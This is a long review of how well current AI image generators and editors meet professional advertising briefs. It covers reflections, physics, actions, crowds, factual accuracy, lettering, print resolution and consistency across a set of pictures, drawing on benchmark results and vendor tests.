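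*From Statics to Dynamics* (2026) reports a score of 64.9 for PhysicEdit, a physics-aware editor, compared with 61.3 for Qwen-Image-Edit. The improvement may be larger, because the 61.3 looks like a mistake. The paper gives Qwen-Image-Edit the same eight category scores as Pu and colleagues do, and these average 57.8.

### Mirrors

The cup's reflection is harder to get right in the approved café picture than in a new one, because the table, two people and mirror are already in fixed positions. Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fill My Mirror* that a model generating a whole scene can choose an arrangement with an easy reflection. In an existing room, the cup may have only one correct reflection.

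Small errors in a mirror's angle also have large effects. Turning a mirror by 5° turns the reflected view by 10°, which shifts the visible part of a wall three metres away by about half a metre. A brick wall turned by 5° would look almost unchanged. A model can therefore learn what bricks look like from other pictures of bricks, but it can learn little about what a particular mirror should show from pictures of other mirrors.

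Most of what a mirror reflects is usually outside the picture. In Basson and colleagues' artificial scenes, the visible part of the room determined only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average. *MirrorWorld* (2026) found a similar figure for video, where flipping and pasting visible pixels filled only 16% of the mirror. Even those pixels rarely matched the correct view, because a mirror shows the scene from another position. *MirrorVerse* (2025) found the same fault in an earlier mirror model, whose reflection of a slightly turned chair looked cut out and pasted onto the glass.

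Basson and colleagues also tested models on 50 real photographs with the mirrors blanked out, and compared the results with the original reflections, especially in areas where the rest of the photograph determined what the mirror should show. In those areas, the typical error for FLUX.1 Fill was roughly 21% of the full range from black to white. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 was off by about 31%, partly because it sometimes left the mirror blank. These errors are large, although the measure also penalises a good reflection that is slightly out of place.

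Their own method estimates the room's three-dimensional shape, reflects it across the mirror and uses FLUX.1 Fill to complete what is missing. This reduced the error only to about 19% and doubled the time per picture to 100 seconds. Inaccurate estimates of the room's shape still caused mistakes. The method also handles only a single flat mirror, so it wouldn't help with a watch's curved steel case.

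This test included no current products from OpenAI, Google or Black Forest Labs. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.3 for reflections in PICABench, which suggests that it does better than the older models. But that score covers all reflective surfaces and is based on yes-or-no questions, not on comparisons with real reflections.

### Support, liquids and glass

Objects also have to look as if they touch and support one another. In some of Farid's DALL·E 2 pictures, a cube's shadow was separated from the base of the cube. This kind of gap makes an object look like it is floating. On a café table, it would probably bother viewers more than a shelf with the wrong vanishing point.

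Physical support is harder to get right when an edit removes an object. If an art director asks a model to remove the stand under a tilted watch, the watch has to lie down, as a retoucher would see at once. The model can follow the instruction literally and leave the watch hanging in the air. The best models scored under 59 in the causality category, which includes such cases.

For *PhyEditBench*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on events such as pouring, breaking and falling. They took 238 sequences from real videos, gave each model a starting frame and asked for a later one. GPT-4o scored the results. Most open models that edit a still picture directly found liquids and breaking objects especially difficult. The closed models, such as Seedream 4.0, did much better, as did ChronoEdit-14B, an open model that generates the frames in between as a short video.

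Most models did better at a single short step than at going straight from the first frame to the last. So a designer who wants to show coffee halfway into a cup might start from a photograph in which the coffee is already flowing. But successive edits cause drift, so several short steps aren't necessarily better than one long one.

Another 35 tasks involved depicting impossible physics, and no model handled them reliably. This matters in advertising because ads often show something impossible, such as coffee flowing upwards. The art director needs the model to break one physical rule and follow the rest.

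Transparent objects combine several problems. A round glass of water works like a lens and can swap left and right in the background. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 36.4 for refraction, and the training on video pairs did not change that score. GPT Image 1.5 reached 62.3, so newer models are better but still far from reliable.

Removing reflections from glass is another common retouching job. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Single Image Reflection Removal in the Wild* (2026) tested several gpt-image and Nano Banana models on photographs with such reflections. Gpt-image-2 and the Nano Banana models restored sharp detail and left fewer ghostly traces than conventional tools. However, the generated pictures didn't always line up exactly with the originals, and models sometimes mistook a reflection for an object behind the glass. In a photograph of a watch, this mistake could turn a highlight on the glass into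 an extra mark on the dial.

### Which errors matter to a client

A strict geometric check would reject many good illustrations. In a loose drawing of a café, the illustrator may have bent the perspective on purpose. The picture only has to convey an idea, and viewers are unlikely to trace the edges of a shelf to check the perspective.

Perspective errors are much more noticeable in architecture because a façade consists largely of long parallel edges. *ControlVP* (2025) finds that inconsistent vanishing points are a particular problem in such scenes, and offers a tool that uses the outlines of buildings to correct them. These errors matter even more when somebody turns the picture into a 3D model, since the software has to reconstruct a building that couldn't exist. A developer who sells flats from a picture also needs the windows and balconies to match the plans.

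Errors in depicting products matter too. The watch company will notice if the mirror shows a different strap, or if the case has the proportions of another watch.

Composites are probably the hardest case, because everything added to the plate (the original photograph) has to match its existing camera view, light and shadows. Sarkar and colleagues show two examples from ObjectStitch, a 2023 compositing tool. In one, the sun is behind the camera but an added object's shadow falls to the right. Newer tools may do this better, but they still have to match the plate and can't switch to an easier scene.

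For the watch advertisement, 3D software may therefore be safer for the watch and its reflection. It calculates both from the same 3D model of the objects, camera and light, so they will agree if the designer matches the camera and light to the photograph. An image model could still generate the rest of the café, where a slightly crooked shelf is unlikely to put off buyers.

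## Can models show events and real places?

A picture of the café can have perfect shadows and reflections and still be wrong. The two people might be waving when the brief asked for a handshake, or the café might be made up when the client wanted a real one.

Suppose the watch company also sponsors a city marathon and wants a picture of the finish. The runner's chest should be touching the tape, and one official should hold the tape while another checks a watch. If the picture is of last year's race, it has to show the woman who won, in the kit she wore. It may also have to show the real square, with the town hall behind the finish line. An invented race only has to meet the first two requirements, which anyone with the brief can check by looking at the picture, whereas most viewers might not notice if the winner or the town hall were wrong.

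### The right moment

To show an action, a model has to draw the right stage of it and a pose that a body could hold at that stage. An edit also has to leave everything else unchanged. *MotionEdit* (Wan, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits and found that even commercial models struggled with complicated movements. Its examples include an extra foot and a car that stayed still when it should have moved. When asked to turn a dental worker away from a patient and have her bend down to adjust the chair, FLUX.1 Kontext changed how the people looked.

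The researchers blame the training examples. Earlier collections of edits mostly change colours, textures or objects, and the few that change an action often do it badly. They therefore took 10,157 pairs of frames from short videos, each pair showing the same scene before and after a movement. Software estimates how far each pixel moved and in which direction, then compares the model's edit with the video. For each pixel, the error in direction is

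½ × (1 − cos(*angle between the two movements*))

which is 0 if the movements agree, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A separate penalty applies if too little moves, since a model could otherwise preserve the picture by doing nothing. Training FLUX.1 Kontext with this measure raised its overall quality score by more than 10%. However, the videos were themselves AI-generated, so the "correct" frame shows how a video model thinks people move. There is also more than one right way to bend down.

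*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models on 1,000 edits in which the model has to work out the result, such as how a scene will look some time later. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst did best of the 58 models and systems, with 56.6% correct. Recent models usually kept the picture consistent and plausible, and most of their mistakes were in working out what should change. The test includes spatial and logical puzzles, so a model might do better or worse at showing sport.

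Art directors often know exactly what the result should look like, so they can specify it themselves. With *SI-Edit* (2026), a user draws a rough line where an arm should go, and the model moves the arm while keeping the person's stance and appearance. For an image of a runner at the finish line, a drawn line is probably easier to get right than a written description of the arm's position.

In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator already had trouble choosing what to change. The Decoder's *GPT-4o makes beautiful images but fails basic reasoning tests, UCLA study finds* reports that when researchers asked it to remove only the seated people from a picture, it also removed standing people in the background. When they asked it to replace a horse's reflection with a lion, it changed the horse too. It also placed a dog on the left after they told it that "left" would mean "right". OpenAI has replaced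 that generator several times, but the 56.6% suggests that instructions requiring some thought still often fail.

### Several people, each doing something

To draw a scene with several people, a model has to include the right number, avoid mixing up their faces and clothes, and give each action to the right person. In *Composing People Together*, Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) asked for a priest cupping his hands while an assistant pours water over them from a jug. FLUX.1 [dev] drew suitable people for such scenes, but none of the paper's pictures from it or the older SDXL showed the assistant pouring water over the priest's hands.

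They wrote prompts for many such scenes at three levels of detail and had a vision-language model check the pictures. FLUX.1 [dev] got 71% right with the shortest prompts, 56% with the middle ones and 39% with the most detailed. Some decline is inevitable, since a longer prompt contains more that can go wrong. It is still a problem for art direction, because a brief for a particular picture is usually detailed.

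Boxes didn't solve this. Two models that take a box and a description for each person got 6% and 4% right with the most detailed prompts. A box can put the assistant beside the priest, but it doesn't specify what the assistant's hands are doing. Those two models are older, so FLUX 3's boxes may work better, but they have the same limitation.

Adding people one at a time with an ordinary editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, didn't help either. It got 28% right. Peng and colleagues had more success by building up the scene as stick figures, one person at a time, and drawing the finished picture only at the end. Their method, based on FLUX.1 [dev], got 56% right with the most detailed prompts. When 20 people compared its pictures with FLUX.1 [dev]'s, they preferred the new method's 63% of the time and FLUX.1 [dev]'s 28% of the time.

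Advertising images often also have to show particular people. In *MIBE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a reference image for each of two to eight people or objects, with instructions for how these subjects should interact. Two human judges checked each picture for missing or duplicated subjects, wrong faces or clothes, and wrong actions.

| Model | Both judges accepted everything | At least one judge accepted each criterion |
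|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Nano Banana | 19.0% | 34.9% |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 4.6% | 18.4% |

The share of pictures a single judge would have approved must lie between the two columns. The gap is wide because the judges often disagreed about appearance and actions. Nano Banana had different prompts from the other three, so its comparison with them is less certain.

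These scores are low partly because many of the scenes were crowded. Asked to draw six people and two objects, GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 4.5 and FLUX.2 each left one subject out. In another picture, Seedream left out a man in a black suit and gave his shirt and tie to a man in a bomber jacket. When a prompt gave one person two things to do, Nano Banana sometimes drew that person twice or left out one of the actions. The café's handshake should be much easier because it needs only two people. An earlier test, *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), also found that most methods often failed to draw the right number of people unless the user marked where each should go.

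A studio can't easily leave the sorting to software either. Programs trained to predict which pictures people like agreed with the judges only 49% to 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The table leaves out Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's models after GPT-Image-1.5, so current products may do much better.

### Events with known facts

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to show the winners of the 2022 men's football World Cup raising their trophy. The prompt didn't name the country, so a model had to identify the team as Argentina and show what its players wore. Viewers who remember the evening will also expect Lionel Messi to have a black cloak over his shirt, which a generic picture of happy footballers would leave out.

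On prompts about particular people, things and places, Nano Banana scored 87.3 out of 100, GPT-Image-1 85.7 and FLUX.1-dev 50.5. The top two scores are impressive for 2025, but all three include partial credit and points for picture quality, so they don't measure how many of the pictures a newspaper could print.

WISE, an older test with 1,000 prompts on culture, time, place and science, has little room left to measure progress. *ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.89 out of 1 for the original Nano Banana and 0.87 for the newer Nano Banana Pro. *RS-Gen* (2026) reports 0.825 for GPT-Image-1 on an updated version of the test with a different judge. WISE also gives points for realism and beauty, which current models rarely lack.

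The same two Nano Banana models score only about 29 out of 100 on WorldGenBench-Humanities, which has 732 prompts about 244 countries and regions and a checklist of facts for each prompt. A model can evidently get many general facts about the world right and still get most details about a particular country wrong.

A model can make attractive pictures and still get facts wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, found that Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but was among the weakest at getting facts right, while Nano Banana 2 was the best. The researchers work for the maker of Kling, a competing model, but Kling Image 3.0 Omni also did poorly. Models usually drew the right objects but made more mistakes with labels and with how the objects related to one another.

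*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the hardest recent test. It has 801 prompts, such as one for a compass on a boat, with the compass needle pointing towards the setting sun. Under its strict scoring, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Software marks the relevant objects in the picture, for example by extending the line of the needle, and a program then checks whether the line meets the sun.

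| Model | World knowledge | Quantity and precision | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 27.5 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 10.5 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 6.8 | 13.2 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The numbers are percentages. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so a model that passes 15% of them may pass most ordinary ones. The scores also leave out pictures that the software couldn't measure. The scores do show that OpenAI's image models have improved with each release listed here, and that even the best models are still weak on facts.

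GPT-6 Astra, in the top row, is a language model rather than an image model. It had internet access and wrote a small program to draw each picture. Its pictures matched the prompts better but looked less attractive. This approach could suit a map of the marathon route, but not a photograph of the finish.

### Dice, keyboards and town halls

Some objects have to follow a rule wherever they appear. *Systematic Analysis on GPT-4o, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu (Lindström, 2025), tested 25 of them, including dice, musical instruments and computer keyboards. Each model drew every object four times. GPT-4o got 31% right, DALL·E 3 12% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 11%. DALL·E 3 drew one die with five dots on every visible side.

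Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is the quantity column above, which covers details such as exact angles and ruler readings. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator for developers, scored 2.7, while GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 13.2. That is a large improvement, but the newer model could still easily get a keyboard wrong.

A particular town hall is harder for a model to draw correctly than a die. Dice follow a rule, and the training pictures contain thousands of correct examples. Other town halls don't show how many windows this one has, or whether its clock is to the left of the door. A model trained on few pictures of it will draw a typical town hall for the region. People who live there will see at once that it is wrong, even if tourists may like it.

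### Thinking and searching before drawing

In many systems, a language model now rewrites the prompt before the image model draws anything. If the prompt mentions only "the team that won the 2022 World Cup", the language model can replace this with Argentina and describe the shirts. The image model still has to draw the team from that description, but it doesn't have to infer who won or what they wore.

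Spelling out the facts in a prompt helps weaker models most. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, FLUX.1-dev's score for particular people, things and places rose from 50.5 to 75.6, while Nano Banana's rose only from 87.3 to 90.2. FLUX could apparently draw much of what it had failed to infer. In Yu and colleagues' test, spelling out the facts raised the share of correct pictures from 27% to 41%. For prompts that relied on an unstated fact, the share rose from 33% to 67%.

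However, the benefit depends on how good the rewriter is. Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall score on GenOlympiad from 14.9 to 33.0, but PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised rewriting model, made almost no difference. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the world knowledge score reached only 17.8, and the spatial reasoning score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A correct description doesn't help if the image model can't draw what it describes. An art director who knows the facts can get some of the same benefit by putting them in the brief.

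Search adds facts that neither the art director nor the model knows. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, trained a language model to do this in several steps:

1. It looks for gaps in the request, such as who won the race.
2. It searches the web for text and reads promising pages.
3. It searches for pictures of the people, buildings or objects involved.
4. It repeats these searches until it has enough, then writes a new prompt and picks reference images.
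5. An image model draws the picture from the prompt and the references.

The third step is what improves the accuracy of places and faces. Nano Banana Pro could already search for text, such as a description of a town hall as Gothic with two towers, but not for pictures. With Gen-Searcher, its score for making people and things look right rose from 30.5 to 43.0 on prompts about popular culture and news, and from 39.5 to 45.1 on a second group that includes architecture, history and sport. Its scores for text in the pictures barely changed, and its pictures became slightly less attractive.

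Even the improved scores are less than half the maximum. They also measure accuracy only indirectly, because GPT-4.1 compared each result with an image that Nano Banana Pro had generated from references found by search. People checked the test examples, but a photograph of the actual building would have been a better standard.

Zhao and colleagues go further with ToolArtist, a single model that both searches and draws. It can check its own picture for missing elements, search again and redraw.

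### A view nobody photographed

Search can find only what somebody has put online. Suppose the watch company wants the marathon finish as seen from a third-floor window across the square. The web may have hundreds of photographs of the town hall from the street but none from that window. The model can estimate how the façade would look from higher up, but it has to invent the roof behind the parapet and the courtyard beyond it because none of the photographs show them.

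Old photographs cause a less obvious problem. If the town has put up scaffolding or replaced the café on the corner since they were taken, a model could follow them faithfully and still show the square as it used to look. For an event, there may be no photograph of the moment needed. Pictures of the winner before and after the finish don't show her expression as she touched the tape, or who was standing behind her.

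A better image model can't recover this information, because its input doesn't contain it. Somebody has to photograph the place, or the client has to accept a guess, which is usually fine for a mood picture. An architect's plans or a 3D scan could show the shape of the roof, but not what the square looked like on the day of the race.

### Clients who need the truth

A news photograph is evidence that something happened in front of a camera, but a generated picture of a race finish is not, even if every detail is right, because the model could have drawn a different winner just as convincingly. A picture editor can't use it to show that the race took place, but could print a generated picture as an illustration, as *The New Yorker* did with its portrait of Sam Altman, which it credited as AI-generated.

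Documentary makers have more freedom to use generated images, since they already use drawings and actors for scenes that no camera recorded. But a drawing can leave a face vague when nobody knows what the person looked like. A photorealistic model fills in the face, the buttons and the wallpaper, and viewers can't tell which details come from research.

Customers use the pictures in travel advertising to judge what they will get. A generated balcony with a sea view is plausible for a seaside hotel, but it misleads people if the real balcony faces a car park. Editing a real photograph is safer, and small changes such as removing a litter bin do no harm. An edit might still mislead customers if it hides a building site that will be there all summer.

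Makers also restrict pictures of real people. They have good reason to, since Sun and colleagues warn that models with better reasoning could produce more convincing fakes, including false advertisements and propaganda. But a filter that blocks requests for a named athlete stops honest clients as well as forgers. The watch company might have the winner's written permission and still get a refusal. It could ask for an invented runner instead, but then the picture would no longer show last year's race.

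## Is the detail good enough to deliver?

An invented runner doesn't have to look like a real person, but she still needs five fingers on each hand, a legible race number and shoelaces that go through the holes. People may miss mistakes in these details on a phone, but a client usually checks the image at full size before paying, and magazine readers can look at it for as long as they like.

### Hands and short labels

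In simple pictures, the newest image models seldom produce the malformed hands and nonsense lettering that earlier models were notorious for. For its *AI Realism Test*, updated in October 2026, getimg.ai, which sells access to image models, gave 25 of them the same prompts. One prompt described four friends outside a nightclub, one checking a phone and another lighting a cigarette. All eight models added in October, including GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3, drew every hand intact, but most of the older 17 didn't. The same eight also printed a five-line perfume label correctly, where GPT Image 1 had written "EAU DE PARTUW".

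For most prompts, getimg.ai made only one picture per model and judged it by eye, so a clean result doesn't mean that failures are rare. Another vendor, Triple Whale, which sells marketing software, compared ten pictures, found no garbled text and declared the problem solved. Its *Sixty Ads, Five Models* withdraws that claim, because a larger test with 12 prompts and five models found eight text defects in 60 pictures. At that rate, ten pictures would all be clean about a quarter of the time.

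| Model | Pictures with correct lettering, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 12 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 11 |
| Grok Imagine | 11 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8 |

Nano Banana Pro mirrored brand names in three pictures and labelled a tube "FIRASE WASH". One person judged all the pictures, and there were only twelve per model. A model that fails on one picture in five would pass all twelve about 7% of the time.

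The best models can also handle long text. *UltraText Bench* (2026) uses 432 prompts, each with four to twelve separate pieces of text in English or Chinese. GPT Image 2 scored 99.35 out of 100, Nano Banana 2 scored 97.00 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 57.96. Weaker models did much worse with longer text. Qwen-Image-2512, for example, scored 86.50 on the easiest English prompts and 42.86 on the hardest. These scores came from a vision-language model that gave full marks to at least one picture with damaged small characters, so images from a model that scores near 100 may still contain errors a proofreader would catch.

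### Zips, book spines and bottles

Other small details are less reliable. When Notebookcheck zoomed in on its Nano Banana Pro picture of a woman with a banana, the teeth of her jacket's zip were unevenly spaced on one side and disappeared halfway along the other. The snap fasteners had D-shaped holes, the collar had fur on only one side, and her middle finger was too wide. Notebookcheck also lists fabric, knitwear, jewellery and tyre treads as common weak points. Many of these are repeated patterns, where each tooth or stitch has to match its neighbours. A failure rate can't be worked out from a single picture, and nobody seems to have counted how often current models get such details wrong.

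Background lettering is better documented. In getimg.ai's test, book spines were the most common failure, and even GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst wrote "Mediterranaan" on one. The prompt asked for stacks of books without giving titles, so the models had to invent them. An art director can avoid this by supplying the titles or asking for plain spines.

Another prompt supplied all the text for an electric bicycle advertisement, in seven blocks of different sizes. The newest models mostly got the headline right and made their mistakes in smaller lines. FLUX 3 changed "ARC MOBILITY" to "ARO MOBILITY", and Seedream 5.0 Flash left out the price and gave the battery capacity as 500 watt-hours instead of 540. The wrong battery figure is the most dangerous of these errors because it looks fine but makes a false claim about the product.

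Models can also change a product's shape. Grok Imagine altered a shaving-gel bottle's shape in four of Triple Whale's six concepts for the brand. The prompts described the bottle in words, so a product photograph might have helped. Models sometimes add other companies' branding too. Nano Banana Pro put an Amazon logo on a cardboard box, and several models in getimg.ai's test put real clubs' kit designs and sponsors' logos on a football shirt.

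Image models have become much better at rendering skin. In getimg.ai's close-up portraits, several older models made it look waxy, while GPT Image 2.5 and Nano Banana 2.1 gave it natural pores and uneven colour. The remaining faults were subtler. FLUX 3 added unrequested blue eyeliner, and FLUX.2 [max] drew the eyebrows so sharply that they looked frozen. A cosmetics client would probably reject both images, because they are meant to sell the make-up.

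### A letter eight pixels high

Small details fail partly because the model works on a compressed grid, with few cells for each detail. Suppose a line of lettering on the watch dial is 24 pixels high at print size, or about 2 millimetres. If the model makes a one-megapixel picture and other software enlarges it to fill the page, the letters start out only about 8 pixels high. The table gives each letter's height in cells.

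| Pixels per side of each cell | Generated at print size | Generated at one megapixel |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 cells | 1 cell |
| 16 | 1.5 cells | 0.5 cells |
| 32 | 0.75 cells | 0.25 cells |

Larger cells can make up for this by holding more numbers, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, explain. For a picture of height *H* and width *W*, with cells *f* pixels wide that hold *C* numbers each, the grid holds this many numbers:

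*C* · *H* · *W* / *f*²

FLUX.1 compresses an image by storing 16 numbers for each 8-by-8-pixel cell, an average of 0.25 per pixel. FLUX.2 stores 128 for each 16-by-16-pixel cell, or 0.5 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues compressed and decoded about 3,000 pictures of text, with English letters about 10 pixels high and Chinese characters about 16, and used software to read the text before and after. The two readings matched on about 95% of characters for both FLUX models, although FLUX.2 uses a quarter as many cells. They matched on just 15% for a version of another system, Cosmos, that stores 16 numbers for each 16-by-16-pixel cell.

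*RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with small text in images of 256 by 256 pixels. After compression and decoding, software could correctly read 37% of the text with Stable Diffusion 3's system, 52% with FLUX.1's and 67% with FLUX.2's. Small faces also stayed closer to the originals with each successive system. Neither test involved generating images, so all the damage came from compression.

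Compression can't explain every mistake, because models also draw sharp but incorrect letters. In *UltraText Bench*, the faster version of the Z-Image model scored higher than the standard version for text clarity (74.4 against 70.6) but much lower for correctness and completeness (40.8 against 55.5). Text that looks sharp therefore still needs proofreading.

Enlarging a picture can't recover lost lettering either. Suppose software shrinks a picture by averaging each block of four pixels into one. A plain grey patch with the values 120, 120, 120, 120 becomes 120, and so does a patch of stitching with 0, 240, 0, 240. An upscaler given only the 120 has to guess which patch it came from. *Hallucination Score* (2025) calls it infeasible to restore all the missing detail. When software enlarges a one-megapixel picture to fill the magazine page, about 88% of the pixels are new.

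These guesses are often wrong for text. *TGSR* (2026) deliberately degraded pictures, then enlarged them with PASD, a generative upscaler. Labelling software classed 76.71% of 271,226 pieces of text in the results as invented. Clean pictures from a current model would probably fare better.

*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a general image model. Its restored pictures were sharper and their text was easier to read, but they contained invented textures and shifted colours. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) say in *VHA* that standard upscaling measures don't check whether new detail matches the original. An invented weave in the tablecloth does no harm, but the designer should generate the dial at print size or paste in a photograph of it.

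### What the printer needs

Even a correct picture can be unusable if the file doesn't meet the printer's requirements. Printers usually ask for bleed, an extra margin that they trim off. Adding an eighth of an inch on each side increases the magazine page from 2,550 by 3,300 pixels to about 2,625 by 3,375.

| Requirement | Current tools that help |
|---|---|
| Print size | FLUX 3.1 Image, up to 16 megapixels; Ideogram 4.6, up to 4K |
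| Exact colour | FLUX 3 Image accepts hex codes; Photoshop can correct colours and convert them for print |
| Bit depth | Photoshop can edit with 16 bits per colour channel |
| Separate layers | Photoshop puts Generative Fill and Relight results on their own layers; Ideogram lists editable text layers |
| Transparency | Ideogram lists a background remover; Photoshop can make and correct cut-outs |

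Size is the easiest of these requirements for an image model to meet. Ideogram's specifications for version 4.6 cover resolution, quality settings and reference images, but not bit depth or colour profiles, so a designer will still do much of the preparation in Photoshop or a similar program.

An image model may not exactly match a hex code in the prompt, so the designer should measure the colour in the finished image. A hex code also specifies a screen colour, and magazines print with four inks that can't reproduce some bright screen colours. Even a plain brown strap contains many browns, because one side is in shadow. If a company needs its exact red on a logo, the designer should add the logo after the image is generated.

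Bit depth sets how many brightness levels each colour channel can have. Eight bits give 256 levels and sixteen give 65,536. Suppose the plain café wall brightens from 190 to 200 across the page. In an 8-bit file, each level covers a band about 2 centimetres wide. The bands are hard to see until the designer raises the contrast, which makes the steps between them larger. Converting the finished file to 16 bits doesn't restore the missing levels, though adding a little grain can hide the bands.

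Layers remove part of the lettering problem. A designer normally sets the headline, price and small print in a layout program, where they stay editable and spelled as typed. The image model then only has to draw the text on objects in the picture, such as the watch dial.

Transparency matters when the company wants the watch without the café. A pixel at the edge may be half steel and half wall, so the file needs to record how opaque it is and the steel's own colour. If some of the wall's colour remains, the watch gets a pale outline on a dark background. Hair and glass are harder to cut out because many of their pixels are partly transparent.

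### One watch in four pictures

The watch company ordered three more pictures after the first, all with the same watch. Researchers have proposed what "the same" should mean. *ProductConsistency* (2026) counts a change in a logo's style, position or proportions as a change to the product. *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026) also requires the silhouette, materials and fine details to stay the same, but allows a new camera angle. *ProductWebGen* (2026) is stricter about watermarks, requiring the identical element in every picture. A designer can easily meet that requirement by pasting in the same file each time, but a model that redraws the watermark may change it.

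Current models are fairly good at reproducing a face from a reference image. getimg.ai supplied a portrait of a young man with golden curls and asked for a backstage photograph of him with wet-look hair. Nine of the 25 models, including GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3, got its top rating for likeness, and six got its lowest. The most common mistake was straightening the curls. Each model made only one picture, so the test didn't measure whether the face would stay consistent across a set.

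Pictures in a set can differ more from each other than from the reference. If the watch case is 2% too wide in one picture and 2% too narrow in the next, the two widths differ by 4%. An art director should therefore compare the pictures with each other as well as with the reference.

GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues' test of very difficult prompts, includes a category for consistency between distant parts of a picture, such as whether a character's hat, clothes and rings stay the same across the panels of a comic.

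| Model | Everything correct | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 24.4% | 43.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.9% | 29.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 9.8% | 25.9 |

The model can match the panels to each other because it draws them together, whereas the watch company's pictures come from separate requests. According to *GenShield* (2026), Nano Banana Pro can keep up to five people consistent, though this describes what the model is designed to do, not how often it succeeds.

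The safest method is to give the model the same approved photographs for every picture, because errors would build up if each result became the reference for the next. A company with many campaigns could also train a model on its own products, but for a single watch it may be cheaper to photograph it from four angles and add the photographs to generated scenes.

### Twelve requirements, or forty

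Small failure rates multiply over a long brief, as they did with Cazzaniga's prompts. If a picture meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all the requirements of a 12-item brief in 54% of attempts, but those of a 40-item brief in only 13%:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54  0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

A user who starts again after every failure would need, on average, about two attempts to meet 12 requirements and about eight to meet 40. That may be acceptable when a picture takes seconds to generate, although somebody has to check all 40 requirements each time.

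Local repair changes the sum. A picture with 40 requirements has two failures on average. If the user can correct each failure without touching anything else, and each correction also works 95% of the time, a requirement remains wrong only if both attempts fail. Its chance of being right rises to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance that all 40 are right is

0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.90

One round of repairs therefore raises the success rate from 13% to 90%, provided that fixing one requirement doesn't spoil the others. If each repair has a 1% chance of spoiling each of the other 39 requirements, all 39 stay intact only 68% of the time after one repair and about 46% of the time after two.

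The independence of failures is only an assumption. If all the failures fall in the same pictures, 95% of pictures could meet every requirement, however long the brief is. If each failure falls in a different picture, only 40% would meet all 12 requirements, and possibly none would meet all 40.

Requirements also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of meeting each of the first 11 requirements, but only a 50% chance of meeting the twelfth, a correct dial. The average success rate is still about 95%, but only 45% of pictures meet all 12 requirements. In that case, the art director should photograph the dial and generate the rest with the model.

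Tests that require everything to be right support the general point, though not the exact formula. *LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,375 tasks with strict requirements, such as three book spines with particular words in a particular order. The best model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, passed 58.69%, as judged by a language model. Ordinary briefs may go better, because the researchers removed some tasks that models found easy. The number of combined requirements didn't explain difficulty by itself, which suggests that an art director should worry more about the hardest requirement than about how many there are.

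### The polished look

A picture can meet every requirement and still look like a typical AI picture. Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* compares Meta's Muse Image, Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0. The reviewer asked for a tired office worker eating instant noodles at midnight, then for a messy kitchen, dirty dishes and harsh light from the refrigerator. All three models made competent pictures, but the rooms looked carefully arranged and attractively lit. The reviewer also noticed a warm yellow tint throughout the comparison.

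The look varies between models. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* compares images that Google's Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT made from the same prompts. The editor found Nano Banana 2's pictures of a dragon and of a couple in a café artificial and ChatGPT's more natural, although the difference was small for a plate of breakfast. These are one person's judgements of a few pictures, but they suggest that image models don't all have the same unavoidable style.

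There is also evidence that users can avoid the polished look through prompting. Triple Whale asked for an unpolished phone snapshot, and Nano Banana 2 produced one that the reviewer found convincing. Grok Imagine made a similar scene too clean and colourful. Nano Banana Pro treated part of the style description as advertising copy and printed "Natural colors, unpolished" on an advertisement. When getimg.ai asked for an untidy bedroom that didn't look like a showroom, Nano Banana 2 and 2.1 did it well, but several other new models made the room a little too tidy.

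Typefaces followed a similar pattern. In Triple Whale's test, GPT Image 2 and Grok Imagine used a requested slab serif, a typeface with thick, square feet, in a flat graphic layout. In photographic scenes, models often replaced the requested typeface with lettering that could plausibly appear on a real bottle.

The polish is therefore best seen as a default, probably because developers train models to make pictures that people find attractive. It becomes a fault when a model keeps it after the art director has clearly asked for something else. A designer can correct an even yellow tint or add grain in seconds, but if a room looks too carefully arranged, they usually have to generate a new image.

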